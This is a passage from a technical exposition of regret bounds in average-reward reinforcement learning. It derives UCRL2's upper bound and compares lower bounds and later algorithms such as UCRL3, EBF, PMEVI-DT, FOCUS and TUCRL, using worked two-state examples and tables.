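### Splitting the overestimate

When extended value iteration stops, the value of every state grows by ρ̃ₖ per iteration, to within 1/√tₖ. This growth is also equal to the optimistic reward plus the expected change in value from the current state to the next. Writing r̃ and p̃ for the optimistic rewards and transition probabilities, one gets for the action a that the policy plays in s

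ρ̃ₖ − r̃(s,a) ≤ Σ p̃(s′|s,a)·w(s′) − w(s) + 1/√tₖ, with the sum over next states s′.

Here w is uᵢ minus the midpoint between its highest and lowest values. The subtraction changes nothing because the probabilities sum to 1, and the lemma then gives |w(s)| ≤ D/2 for every state s. The inequality means that if a state's reward in the model is below the predicted average, the expected gain in value from the next transition must make up the difference. In the example episode, the optimistic reward in x was 0.08 against a predicted average of 0.83. The shortfall of 0.75 equals the optimistic probability of reaching y, 0.21, times the difference in value of 3.6.

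In the true MDP the same action makes less progress. Jaksch and colleagues therefore divide the predicted progress, Σ p̃(s′|s,a)·w(s′) − w(s), into two parts:

Σ (p̃(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a))·w(s′) and Σ p(s′|s,a)·w(s′) − w(s).

The first part is the transition error. Both p̃ and p lie within one radius of the estimate p̂, so their 1-norm distance is at most two radii. Multiplying by the largest possible size of w, which is D/2, gives at most D times the radius per visit:

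transition error per visit ≤ D·√(14·S·log(2AT/δ) / Nₖ(s,a)).

The optimistic reward can also exceed the true mean reward by at most two reward radii, which is √(14·log(2SAT/δ)/Nₖ(s,a)). This error is smaller than the transition error because it has no factor of D or S outside the logarithm.

In the example episode, the optimistic chance of reaching y with the wrong action in x was too high by 0.11. Multiplying this by the difference in value of 3.6 gives a transition error of 0.40 per visit to x, where the reward error was 0.08. In y, the optimistic chance of leaving was too low by 0.054, which gives a transition error of 0.19 per visit. The policy spends half its time in each state, so the average error is (0.40 + 0.08 + 0.19)/2 ≈ 0.33 per step, which equals the overestimate found above. The bound on the transition error in x is much larger, at 10 × 0.22 = 2.2 per visit. A factor of 2 arises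 because the bound allows p̃ and p to lie on opposite sides of the estimate, although here the estimate is exact. The remaining factor of 2.8 is the ratio of D to the actual difference in value.

The second part of the predicted progress contains no model error. It compares the current value w(s) with the value that the learner can truly expect after the next step. Summed over an episode, it becomes

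Σ [ Σ p(s′|sₜ,aₜ)·w(s′) − w(sₜ₊₁) ] + w(last state reached) − w(first state),

where the outer sum runs over the steps t of the episode.

Each term in square brackets is the difference between the expected and the actual value of the next state. These differences are zero on average given the past, so their running total is a martingale. Each is at most D in size, and the total over T steps typically grows like D√T. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales, bounds the total by D·√((5/2)·T·log(8T/δ)), again except with probability below δ/(12T^(5/4)).

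The remaining term is the difference in value between the last and first states of the episode, which is at most D. It does not cancel against the next episode's term, because the new policy has new values. There are at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) episodes, so the policy changes add at most D·S·A·log₂(8T/(SA)) in total, which in the example is no more than about 830 after a million steps.

### Summing over visits

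The transition error makes up most of the bound. Its total is at most

D·√(14·S·log(2AT/δ)) × Σ vₖ(s,a)/√(max{1, Nₖ(s,a)}), with the sum over all pairs and episodes.

If UCRL2 updated its estimates after every visit to a state-action pair, the n-th visit would contribute about 1/√n, and N visits would contribute about 2√N in total. UCRL2 keeps the old count for a whole episode, but the count can at most double in that time, so the sum is at most (√2 + 1)·√N. For example, a pair with 16 visits that doubles its count in every episode contributes 1 + 1 + 1.41 + 2 + 2.83 = 8.24, against a limit of 9.66. Late updates can cause a lot of unnecessary play of a wrong action, but they raise this constant only from 2 to about 2.41.

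The sum of √N(s,a) over all pairs depends on how the learner divides its T steps. It is largest when every pair gets T/(SA) visits:

Σ √N(s,a) ≤ SA × √(T/(SA)) = √(SAT).

For example, 100 steps divided equally among four pairs give 4 × √25 = 20, while a division into 70, 10, 10 and 10 gives 17.9. A learner that has found a good policy visits its pairs very unequally, so this step loosens the bound more late in the run than early on.

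The transition error is of order D × √S × √(SAT) = DS√(AT), times the square root of a logarithm. The table shows where each factor comes from.

| Factor | Where it enters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D | The lemma on values | A probability error costs at most the difference in value between states |
| First √S | The transition radius | The 1-norm inequality covers error on all 2^S subsets of states |
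| Second √S, and √A | The sum over pairs | The learner may have to divide its T steps among SA pairs |
| √T | The sum over visits | Errors of order 1/√n add up to order √N for each pair |
| √log(T/δ) | The confidence radii | The sets must hold for all pairs and almost all steps at once |

The first √S does not depend on how many states an action can lead to. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Bourel, Maillard and Talebi, 2020) explains that a 1-norm radius needs an upper limit on the number of possible next states, and without prior knowledge the only safe limit is S. In an MDP with 100 states, an action with two possible outcomes therefore gets the same radius as one that can lead anywhere. Later algorithms have reduced this factor and the dependence on D.

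### How the terms add up to 34

Before simplification, the bound has seven terms. The last column gives their values in the two-state example after 18.2 million steps, with δ = 0.05.

| Source of loss | Upper bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | √((5/8)·T·log(8T/δ)) | 16,000 |
| Wrong confidence sets | √T | 4,000 |
| Random transitions | D·√((5/2)·T·log(8T/δ)) | 315,000 |
| Changes of policy | D·S·A·log₂(8T/(SA)) | 1,000 |
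| Transition error | (√2 + 1)·D·√(14·S·log(2AT/δ))·√(SAT) | 5,007,000 |
| Reward error | (√2 + 1)·√(14·log(2SAT/δ))·√(SAT) | 360,000 |
| Unfinished value iteration | 2·(√2 + 1)·√(SAT) | 41,000 |

The total is about 5.7 million, and the transition error accounts for 87% of it. The published formula gives 18.2 million for the same case, and the whole difference comes from simplification. The constant of the transition error is (√2 + 1)·√14 ≈ 9.0. Jaksch and colleagues double it to cover the reward error too, and multiply it by √2 when they replace log(2AT/δ) with 2·log(T/δ), which brings it to 25.5. The other terms, written as multiples of DS√(AT·log(T/δ)), raise the constant to 33.5, which they round up to 34.

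The large constant lets a single formula hold for every T > 1. For short runs the bound is trivial, because regret cannot exceed T and the formula is larger than T. In longer runs the logarithmic term for policy changes is small enough to fit into the constant. Bourel and colleagues also note that UCRL2's bound avoids second-order terms by accepting a rather large constant, so they leave such constants out when they compare published bounds.

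For a given T, the bound can fail because of the rewards, the confidence sets or the random transitions. Each of these failures has probability below δ/(12T^(5/4)), so the probability that any of them occurs is below δ/(4T^(5/4)). These probabilities sum to less than δ over all T ≥ 2, so the theorem holds for all T at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and the user does not have to fix the length of the run in advance.

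Bounding expected regret takes one more step, because a high-probability bound does not limit regret in the cases where it fails. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple conversion that runs the algorithm with δ = 1/T. The bound then fails with probability at most 1/T, and the regret in that case is at most T, so failures add at most 1 to the expectation. For UCRL2 this gives an expected regret of at most 34·D·S·√(2·A·T·log(T)) + 1. The conversion requires the user to know T in advance, because changing δ afterwards would change the algorithm.

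### The bound on the two-state example

With S = A = 2, D = 10 and δ = 0.05, the factor in front of the root is 34 × 10 × 2 × √2 ≈ 962, so that

regret ≤ 962·√(T·log(20T)).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret never exceeds T, and the bound is informative only if it is below T. Squaring both sides of this condition gives T > 924,800·log(20T). At T = 18.2 million the logarithm is about 19.7 and the two sides are equal, so the bound is uninformative for the first 18.2 million steps. At that point the bound is still ten times the loss of a learner that always plays the wrong action, which is 1.8 million. It falls below that learner's loss only after the 2.3 billion steps mentioned earlier.

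Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the threshold only from 18.2 to 22 million steps. The size of the MDP matters far more, since the threshold is roughly proportional to D²S²A. Bourel and colleagues computed the diameter of RiverSwim, which has two actions, as 14.72 with 6 states and 328.06 with 100. The bound falls below T after about 410 million steps with 6 states and about 87 trillion with 100.

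These thresholds depend heavily on how the analysis bounds the regret. If the seven terms are left as they are, the bound for the two-state example falls below T after 1.6 million steps instead of 18.2 million. Also replacing D with Dai and Walter's κ = 6⅔ reduces this to about 740,000. The algorithm, its confidence sets and its choices are identical in all three cases, so the figure of 18.2 million is a poor guide to how long UCRL2 takes to learn.

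Part of the constant does come from the algorithm itself, though. The 14 under the root comes from the transition radius, which UCRL2 uses to choose a policy, and is one reason the learner needs about 40,000 visits to distinguish the two actions in x. Bourel and colleagues report that UCRL2 and its variants go through long initial phases in simple environments before they start to learn. Their own algorithm, UCRL3, keeps optimism and the doubling rule but uses tighter confidence sets and ignores very unlikely transitions when it plans. Its initial phase was an order of magnitude shorter than UCRL2's, which suggests that the wide confidence sets, rather than optimism itself, cause most of the slow start.

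Jaksch and colleagues also prove that any algorithm must incur regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT) on some MDP. Shihab and colleagues warn against dividing 34 by 0.015 to compare the two bounds. The 34 multiplies DS√(AT·log(T/δ)) in a bound that holds with high probability, while the 0.015 multiplies an expression with smaller powers of D and S and no logarithm, in a bound on expected regret. Shihab and colleagues propose treating two constants as comparable only if the theorems agree on all of these points and on what the learner knows beforehand.

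An upper bound can also have exponents that are too large for a particular family of MDPs. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) studies systems whose state moves up or down by one step at a time, like the length of a queue. For the processes it studies, UCRL2 has regret of order √(AT) up to logarithms, independent of the number of states S, whereas the general bound grows at least in proportion to S.

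## How much of the dependence on diameter and states is unavoidable

UCRL2's regret bound is of order DS√(AT), while the best lower bound for all algorithms is of order √(DSAT). The two differ by a factor of √(DS), which is about 180 for the 100-state RiverSwim with diameter 328. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right exponents for S and D. Later work proved this up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithms that achieve the lower rate may need very long runs or extra information about the MDP.

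### The hard MDP

The lower bound holds for every algorithm, for all S and A of at least 10, for D ≥ 20·log(S)/log(A) and for T ≥ DSA. For each such combination there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which, from any starting state,

expected regret ≥ 0.015·√(DSAT).

The condition on D rules out little, because Jaksch and colleagues prove that the diameter of any MDP is at least log(S)/log(A) − 3. With A actions, a learner can choose among at most A next states in one step, about A² in two steps, and so on.

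The hard MDP consists of two-state blocks like the running example, with a state x that pays 0 and a state y that pays 1:

1. In y, every ordinary action returns to x with probability q = 4/D. In x, about half of the A actions are candidates, and each reaches y with probability q.
2. There are S/2 copies of this block. The remaining actions connect the x states in a tree, so that the learner can move between blocks in a few steps, without reward.
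3. In one block, one candidate reaches y with probability q + ε instead of q.

A learner that knew the good action would stay in the block containing that action and use it. The good action gives an average reward of (q + ε)/(2q + ε), which is about ε/(4q) higher than the 1/2 that any other candidate gives. Since q is 4/D, this advantage is of order εD, so missing the same small difference in probability loses more reward when the diameter is larger.

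The diameter also makes the difference easier to detect, though not by enough to compensate. The number of successes in n tries has a variance of about nq, so a shift of nε stands out only when (nε)² exceeds nq. Each try thus supplies evidence of order ε²/q, or ε²D. The learner has T steps for about SA/4 candidates, which allows of order T/(SA) tries for each. The good action stays hidden as long as ε²D·T/(SA) is below a constant, so ε can be as large as about √(SA/(DT)). The loss over T steps is then

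T × εD ≈ T × D × √(SA/(DT)) = √(DSAT).

The proof makes this precise by comparing the hard MDP with one that has no good action. It also merges all the x states into one, which only makes learning easier because the learner no longer needs any steps to move between blocks.

Take 20 states, 21 actions and D = 40, which gives q = 0.1 and ten blocks with ten candidates each. For a run of a million steps, the proof sets ε to about 0.00063, which raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.5016. The average candidate gets about 5,000 tries, which together provide evidence of about 0.011 in KL divergence. This evidence changes the probability of anything the learner might do by at most 0.075, so the learner usually acts as it would if no candidate were better.

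This example also shows that the printed proof does not reach the stated constant. The theorem's formula gives a regret of at least 1,944, but a learner that never took the good action would have a regret of only about 1,580. The last line of the proof gives 0.015√(D′NT), where D′ = D/4 is the diameter of a block and N is the number of candidates, about SA/4. That is roughly a quarter of the stated bound, or 474 here. The bound is still of order √(DSAT).

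Shihab and colleagues have since proved larger constants by modifying the construction. Their tree is binary and needs only three actions per state for movement, which leaves A − 3 candidates instead of about A/2. They also set the probability of returning from y to about 2/D instead of 4/D, so the blocks account for nearly the whole diameter. The constant depends on the size of the MDP and the length of the run. The table gives four of their seven cases, with the smallest D and T each case allows when S and A are at their minimum for that case.

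| Constant | S at least | A at least | Smallest D | Smallest T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0152 | 24 | 5 | 448 | 5.4 million |
| 0.0200 | 40 | 10 | 64 | 640,000 |
| 0.0239 | 24 | 50 | 56 | 1.7 million |
| 0.0291 | 100 | 100 | 704 | 704 million |

Each row also covers all larger even S and larger A, with thresholds for D and T that grow with S and A. The bounds concern MDPs with a diameter of at most D. The method cannot give a constant above 1/32 ≈ 0.031 in the limit of very large problems.

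Even with larger constants, the lower bound does not predict regret well. Shihab and colleagues ran an optimistic learner on three of their hard families, where the theorem guarantees a regret of at least 102, 276 and 884. The learner's average regret was 31,882, 81,157 and 39,551, respectively. Some of this difference must come from the learner, which is a heuristic without guarantees, and some from looseness in the proof.

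### Fewer next states and a smaller variance

UCRL2 pays one factor of √S because its 1-norm radius allows for every possible set of next states. UCRL2B, the version by Fruit and colleagues that uses Bernstein's inequality, has a separate interval for each next state s′ instead. With N visits and an estimated probability p̂, its width is about

2·√(p̂(1 − p̂)·L/N) + 6L/N,

where L is a logarithm. If the learner has never seen the move to s′, then p̂ = 0 and only the second term remains, which shrinks much faster than 1/√N. The sum of √(p̂(1 − p̂)) over all next states is at most √Γ, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. An action with two outcomes therefore has about the same uncertainty in an MDP with 100 states as in one with three.

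This replaces √S by √Γ, and the variance of the values allows a further reduction from D to √D. UCRL2's proof treats every transition as if it could change the learner's prospects by D. Such large changes do occur, but they cannot occur often. To see why, set the lowest bias to 0 and consider optimal play. By the Bellman equation, the expected bias of the next state is h*(s) + ρ* − r, so its variance is

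E[h*(s′)²] − (h*(s) + ρ* − r)².

Summed over T steps, the terms E[h*(s′)²] − h*(s)² cancel on average except for a remainder of at most sp(h*)². The rest of the variance is at most 2·h*(s)·(r − ρ*) per step, which is at most 2·sp(h*). The total variance is therefore at most about 2·sp(h*)·T, compared with sp(h*)²·T from the cruder argument.

In the running example, the variance of the next state's bias under the good policy averages 1.7 per step, while the squared span is 16. If all the transition probabilities were ten times smaller, the span would rise from 4 to 40 and its square to 1,600, but the average variance would rise only to 19.

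In the proof for UCRL2B, the diameter bounds the span of the optimistic values, so their total variance is of order DT. Combining it with the sum over visits gives a regret of order

√(DΓSAT) + D²S²A,

up to logarithms. For large T this exceeds the lower bound only by √Γ. The hard MDP has Γ = 2, so on that MDP UCRL2B's bound is already of the right order. The second term does not grow with T except through logarithms, but it can dominate for a long time. In the RiverSwim with 100 states, where Γ = 3, it is the larger of the two for the first 24 trillion steps if one ignores constants and logarithms.

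Bourel and colleagues reduce the role of the diameter in a different way. The learner's uncertainty about an action in state s concerns only the states that can come next, and these are often close together even if the MDP as a whole is large. They define the local diameter D_s as the longest expected trip between two states that can follow s, again by the fastest policy. They also replace the number of next states by the local effective support,

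L(s,a) = ( Σ √(p(s′|s,a)·(1 − p(s′|s,a))) )², with the sum over next states s′,

which is always smaller than that number and close to zero if one outcome is almost certain. The leading term of UCRL3's bound is

( D + √( Σ max{D_s²·L(s,a), 1} ) ) · √(T·log(T/δ)), up to a constant, with the sum over all state-action pairs.

In RiverSwim the diameter grows with the number of states, while the local diameters stay at 6.67 or less. The last three columns of the table give the factor that multiplies √(T·log(T/δ)) in each bound, without constants. UCRL2B's factor contains another √log(T), which Bourel and colleagues evaluate at T = 100.

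| States | D | UCRL2 | UCRL2B | UCRL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.7 | 125 | 39 | 30 |
| 20 | 61.4 | 1,736 | 149 | 95 |
| 100 | 328 | 46,394 | 775 | 408 |

UCRL3's bound is consistent with the lower bound. In the hard MDP, the two states of a block are about as far apart as any two states can be, so D_s is of order D. A candidate action has L(s,a) ≈ 4q, which is of order 1/D, so D_s²·L(s,a) is of order D. Summing over all pairs and taking the square root gives √(DSA), as in the lower bound.

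The full bound has a further term of 60·D·K·(SA)^(2/3)·T^(1/3), where K is the number of possible next states. With 100 states and K = 3, this term alone exceeds T for the first 2.9 billion steps. In large problems, UCRL3's proven advantage therefore appears only after many steps, and the evidence for shorter runs is experimental. Bourel and colleagues tested it on RiverSwim with 6 and 25 states, two grid worlds with 20 and 55 states, and a random MDP with 100 states and three actions. In the grid worlds, the learner moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and has to find a reward in the far corner. UCRL3 had lower regret than UCRL2, KL-UCRL and UCRL2B in every environment. Since UCRL2B also uses Bernstein's inequality, Bourel and colleagues credit part of the gain to UCRL3 ignoring very unlikely transitions when it plans.

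### Bias span in place of the diameter

The diameter can be large for reasons unrelated to the reward. Suppose the two-state example had a third action in x, which leads to a new state z with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays in x. State z gives no reward and leads straight back to x. The diameter rises from 10 to 1,010, because a trip from y to z takes on average 10 steps to reach x and then 1,000 tries to reach z. The bias span rises only from 4 to 4.6, because starting in z adds just one step without reward. The larger diameter alone makes UCRL2's bound about 100 times worse, although no good policy ever visits z.

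Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL (2009) was the first algorithm with a bound in terms of the span. It considers only plausible models whose span is at most H, a limit the user supplies. Its regret is of order HS√(AT), but nobody has found an efficient way to do its planning step. SCAL, which Fruit, Pirotta, Lazaric and Ortner published in 2018, achieves a bound of the same order with a simple operation called span clipping. After each step of extended value iteration, it lowers any value above the minimum plus H to that level. In the modified example with z, an H of 5 would keep the learner from treating z as worth a trip of 1,000 steps.

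Zhang and Ji's EBF (2019) was the first of these algorithms to reach the order √(H·SAT). This order is the best possible, because in the hard MDP the biases of x and y differ by about D/8, so the span there is proportional to the diameter. EBF removes the factor √Γ with the help of the optimal bias h*. An error in the transition probabilities matters only through Σ(p̂ − p)·h*, summed over next states. For a fixed h* this is the error of one ordinary average, so its size does not depend on the number of next states. The learner doesn't know h*, but EBF estimates the differences in h* between states and uses them to narrow its confidence set. Like REGAL, it needs H as an input and has no efficient planning step.

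Not knowing H is a harder problem for an algorithm than not knowing D. The true D bounds the span of the optimistic model even if the algorithm does not know D, but the true H gives no such bound. In the example, as long as the data are consistent with z being a state with reward 1 where the learner can stay forever, the optimistic model has a span of about 1,000, while the true span is 4.6. Jaksch and colleagues noted in 2010 that the relation between the two spans was unclear.

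Bartlett and Tewari tried to avoid the problem by guessing H and doubling the guess when necessary, which added another factor of √S to the bound. But Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, reported a major flaw in the proof and suspected that a bound in terms of an unknown span might be impossible.

PMEVI-DT, the algorithm of *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, has regret of order √(sp(h*)·SAT), runs in polynomial time and does not need a known upper bound on the span sp(h*). At the start of each episode, it builds a confidence set for the optimal bias h* and uses it to modify extended value iteration in two ways. A projection keeps the optimistic values inside the set, and a step called mitigation tightens the limits on the transition probabilities. *Model Selection for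 Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) restates the regret bound only for runs of at least c⁵ steps, where c is any upper bound on the span. The learner doesn't need to know c.

### Regret that falls with the variance

The sharpest bounds so far appear to be those in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, March 2026). Their algorithm, FOCUS, adds a bonus to the value of each action, as UCB does for bandits, rather than searching over plausible models. The bonus is larger for actions with fewer visits or more variable outcomes. FOCUS clips the span of its values at H and recomputes them when a visit count has doubled. It also discounts future rewards by a factor of 1 − 1/T per step, so a reward T steps away still counts for about 37% of its value. Their reduction shows that this discounting adds at most about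 2·sp(h*) to the regret over the whole run.

If H is at least twice the span, the regret is of order

√(V·SA) + Γ·H·SA,

up to logarithms. V is the sum, over all steps, of the variance of the next state's value. As in the argument for UCRL2B, V is at most of order sp(h*)·T, so the bound is never worse than the optimal √(sp(h*)·SAT) once T is large. In an easier MDP it can be much better. If every transition is deterministic, then V = 0 and Γ = 1, and for a known span the regret is of order sp(h*)·SA however long the run lasts, again up to logarithms. Talebi and Maillard's earlier bound for KL-UCRL also shrinks with the variance, but it keeps a term of order D√T even in deterministic MDPs.

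Near-constant regret depends on knowing the rewards. Zamir and colleagues treat the reward as a known, fixed function of state and action, so the algorithm only has to learn the transitions. If rewards are noisy and their means unknown, even an MDP with deterministic transitions can contain a bandit problem. Shihab and colleagues point out that regret of order √(SAT) is then unavoidable, even if the bias span is zero.

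FOCUS can also run without knowledge of the span. The user sets H = √(T/(S³A)), which exceeds any fixed span as T grows, and the second term of the bound is then at most of order √(SAT). The regret has the optimal order √((sp(h*) + 1)·SAT) once T reaches about sp(h*)²·S³A. This version no longer has near-constant regret for deterministic MDPs. Zamir and colleagues suggest recovering it in part by first estimating the diameter, which works if the diameter is finite.

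### The price of not knowing the span

Zamir and colleagues also prove that some extra regret is unavoidable when the learner doesn't know the span. Consider an MDP with two states, in which the learner starts in state 1. One action keeps it there and gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives no reward and moves it to state 2 with probability 1/B. In state 2 the learner can collect a reward of 1. In the rich version of the MDP it can stay there and collect 1 at every step, while in the poor version it returns to state 1 each time.

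In the rich version, the best average reward is 1, and the span is B because a learner in state 1 needs about B steps to reach state 2. In the poor version, the best policy never leaves state 1, the average reward is 1/2 and the span is only 1/2. The learner cannot tell the versions apart without visiting state 2, which takes B tries on average. Each try adds about 1/2 to the regret in the poor version. A learner that knew the span was 1/2 could rule out the rich version immediately and avoid this regret.

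The regret from searching for state 2 limits what an algorithm can guarantee. Suppose that a learner guarantees regret of order √(sp(h*)·T) + sp(h*)^α for all MDPs with two states and two actions, with α below 2. Let B be a large multiple of √T. In the rich version the guaranteed regret is then of order T^(3/4) + T^(α/2), which is less than T/4 for large T, so the learner has to find state 2. In the poor version the same search adds regret proportional to B, while the guarantee is only of order √T, so the learner cannot meet both guarantees. With α = 2 there is no contradiction, because the bound for the rich version can exceed T.

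The general theorem shows that algorithms that do not know the span cannot have a lower-order term of the form SA·sp(h*)^α with α below 2. Algorithms that know the span can have a term of order sp(h*)·S²A, as FOCUS does. Even they need a term of order at least sp(h*)·SA, because for any learner and any T up to DSA/32 there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least T/4. Whether the remaining factor of S is necessary is an open question, and Zamir and colleagues conjecture that better algorithms can remove it.

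### How long the optimal rate takes to arrive

The time after which a bound reaches the optimal order is its burn-in. For PMEVI-DT it follows from the full bound, which is of order

√(sp(h*)·SAT) + sp(h*)·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20).

The exponents of T in the two terms, 1/2 and 9/20, are so close that the first term overtakes the second only when T reaches sp(h*)¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰. For two states, two actions and a span of 1, this is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸ steps. The table compares the burn-in times that Zamir and colleagues list, omitting constants and logarithms.

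| Algorithm | Needs the span | Burn-in for S = A = 2, span 1 | Burn-in for S = 10, A = 5, span 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBF | yes | 33,000 | 10¹⁷ |
| PMEVI-DT | no | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶⁴ |
| FOCUS | yes | 16 | 50,000 |
| FOCUS with H = √(T/(S³A)) | no | 16 | 500,000 |

The figures for FOCUS are too small to be realistic predictions because they omit constants and logarithms that would raise them considerably. The difference between FOCUS and PMEVI-DT is still far too large for constants to explain. REGAL and SCAL do not appear because their bounds never reach the optimal order.

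A bound with a long burn-in can still be useful before the burn-in ends. In the two-state example, with a span of 4 and a diameter of 10, PMEVI-DT's bound falls below UCRL2's after about 260 million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is still a long run for such a small MDP. All of these figures describe only what the proof guarantees, not how long the algorithm takes to learn.

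### The disputed place of UCRL-V

*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* describes PMEVI-DT as the first efficient algorithm with the optimal rate and EBF as the only earlier algorithm to reach that rate. But Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, had claimed regret of order √(DSAT) for an efficient algorithm that needs no prior knowledge.

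UCRL-V, the algorithm of Tossou and colleagues, puts a separate Bernstein interval on the probability of every subset of next states. There are 2^S subsets, but the intervals are submodular, so the planner can satisfy all of them by checking only S. UCRL-V also ends episodes earlier than UCRL2. For each state-action pair, it divides the visits during the episode by the visits before it, and it ends the episode when the sum of these ratios reaches 1. Tossou and colleagues credit this rule with removing a factor of √S, since under UCRL2's doubling rule the counts of many pairs can nearly double in one episode.

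There seems to be no published refutation of the theorem, but later papers do not treat the gap as closed in 2019. Zamir and colleagues leave UCRL-V out of their comparison table, though they describe the table as incomplete. Bourel and colleagues and Shihab and colleagues also omit it from the earlier results they compare. None of these papers gives a reason.

UCRL-V's claimed bound is strong enough to warrant some caution. Its lower-order term is 64·DSA times two logarithms, small enough that the leading term dominates almost from the start. If the theorem is correct, UCRL-V has practically no burn-in beyond the roughly DSA steps every learner needs, and it achieves this without knowing the diameter. No later algorithm without prior knowledge comes close to this guarantee. The bound would still be weaker than PMEVI-DT's in MDPs with a span far below the diameter.

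Even with a correct proof, UCRL-V's bound would bring little benefit in small MDPs, because its leading constant is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In the two-state example at a billion steps, it is about 30 times larger than UCRL2's bound. PMEVI-DT and FOCUS are therefore the best evidence that the optimal rate in D is achievable without prior knowledge. Their bounds depend on the span, which never exceeds D, so they imply this rate for large T.

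### Infinite diameter

Unreachable states, which make the diameter infinite, are common in practice. In the taxi problem, a standard test environment, a state consists of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. This gives 500 combinations, of which 100 can never occur. UCRL2 stays optimistic about these states, so it keeps exploring and its regret grows in proportion to T. The regret of REGAL, SCAL and FOCUS grows more slowly than T if they are given a limit on the span, because the limit caps the value they can assign to reaching distant rewards.

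Fruit and colleagues designed TUCRL to handle unreachable states without such a limit. If a pair (s,a) has more than about √(t/(SA)) visits by step t, TUCRL sets its probability of moving to any unvisited state to zero. Pairs with fewer visits keep an optimistic probability of reaching unvisited states. With 3,000 state-action pairs and a million steps, the threshold is about 18 visits. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL periodically reconsiders every pair in case it has missed a rare transition.

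These checks cost regret even if there is nothing left to discover. Bringing up to SA pairs to √(T/(SA)) visits each takes √(SAT) steps in total, and each step loses at most 1. This is no more than the order of the main term. TUCRL's regret is

D_C·√(Γ_C·S_C·AT) + D_C²·S³A,

up to constants and logarithms, where D_C, Γ_C and S_C are the diameter, the largest number of next states and the number of states in the part of the MDP that the learner can reach. The theorem assumes that the learner starts in that part.

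Fruit and colleagues compared TUCRL with UCRL2 and SCAL in the taxi problem over 20 runs, with confidence intervals shrunk to 1% of their theoretical width. UCRL2's regret grew linearly when the unreachable states were present, while TUCRL learned normally. After they removed those states, TUCRL did about as well as UCRL2. SCAL did better than both, helped by its limit on the span.

In a three-state MDP with an unreachable state, SCAL's regret seemed to grow logarithmically, but TUCRL's grew like √T, with a jump at each round of checks. Fruit and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can avoid this growth without knowing the span. In their MDPs, one action in state x gives no reward and leads with probability ε to a state that gives reward 1 forever, while another action gives reward 1/2. If ε = 0, the better state is unreachable and the best average reward is 1/2.

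A learner is efficient here if, for some fixed α and every positive ε, its regret becomes clearly smaller than T after at most a constant multiple of (1/ε)^α steps. For a given T, this deadline equals T when ε is of order T^(−1/α). To find the better state by then, the learner must try the risky action about T^(1/α) times. When ε = 0, its observations are the same as in an unsuccessful search with positive ε, so it tries the action about as many times, and each try adds 1/2 to its regret. The resulting regret grows faster than any power of log(T). UCRL2 and TUCRL meet the definition with α = 2, which gives the √T in the experiment.

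A learner can have logarithmic regret when ε = 0 only if it stops searching early. If ε is in fact positive, the diameter D is 1/ε, and the regret of such a learner can grow linearly in T for a number of steps exponential in D. For D = 50 this is about 5 × 10²¹ steps. SCAL avoids this problem by ignoring rewards that its limit H puts out of range, so it gives no guarantee if ε is positive but smaller than 1/H. Fruit and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that isn't given such a limit should accept √T regret in return for learning in a reasonable time.

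## The logarithmic bound and the reward gap

The lower bound of order √(DSAT) relies on a different MDP for every length of run. The proof gives the good action a smaller advantage in longer runs, so the learner never collects enough data to find it. In a fixed MDP, the advantage doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Once the learner has enough data to tell the policies apart, it loses reward only when it occasionally returns to suboptimal actions. Jaksch and colleagues prove in a second theorem that UCRL2's expected regret in a fixed MDP grows only in proportion to log(T).

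### The two parts of the theorem

The ε-bound holds for every ε > 0. With probability at least 1 − 3δ,

regret ≤ 34²·D²S²A·log(T/δ)/ε + εT.

The gap bound is the logarithmic bound on expected regret for δ = 1/(3T), with its additive constant written out:

expected regret < 34²·D²S²A·log(T)/g + 1 + Σ ⌈1 + log₂ τ(s,a)⌉·τ(s,a), with the sum over all pairs.

τ(s,a) is the longest settling time of any policy that plays a in s. A policy's settling time is the number of steps after which its expected average reward stays within g/2 of its long-run average. The sum does not depend on T. A user who doesn't know T can guess it and double the guess whenever the run exceeds it, which gives a bound of the same form with a larger constant.

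The ε-bound is never tighter than the square-root bound. Let B = 34·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)), so that the square-root bound is B√T and the ε-bound is B²/ε + εT. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the ε-bound is at least 2B√T for every ε. The argument behind it is still useful because it bounds the number of steps that UCRL2 spends in episodes with a high loss.

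### Counting the steps in bad episodes

Jaksch and colleagues call an episode ε-bad if the learner loses more than ε per step in it, compared with ρ*. Suppose that the ε-bad episodes up to step T contain L steps in total. The loss in these episodes is then at least εL. The square-root argument, applied to these L steps alone, also limits the loss to B√L. Therefore

εL ≤ B√L, so L ≤ B²/ε², and the loss is at most B√L ≤ B²/ε.

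D and S appear squared in the theorem because B contains one factor of each and the final bound contains B². Any looseness in B is also squared. The square-root bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS), and the logarithmic bound exceeds DSA·log(T)/g, the rate that the analogy with bandits suggests, by a factor of DS.

In the two-state example with ε = 0.05, the limit on L is 370 million × log(T/δ). With δ = 0.05, this limit is below T only when T exceeds about 9.6 billion steps.

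The square-root argument needs three changes before it applies to the bad episodes alone:

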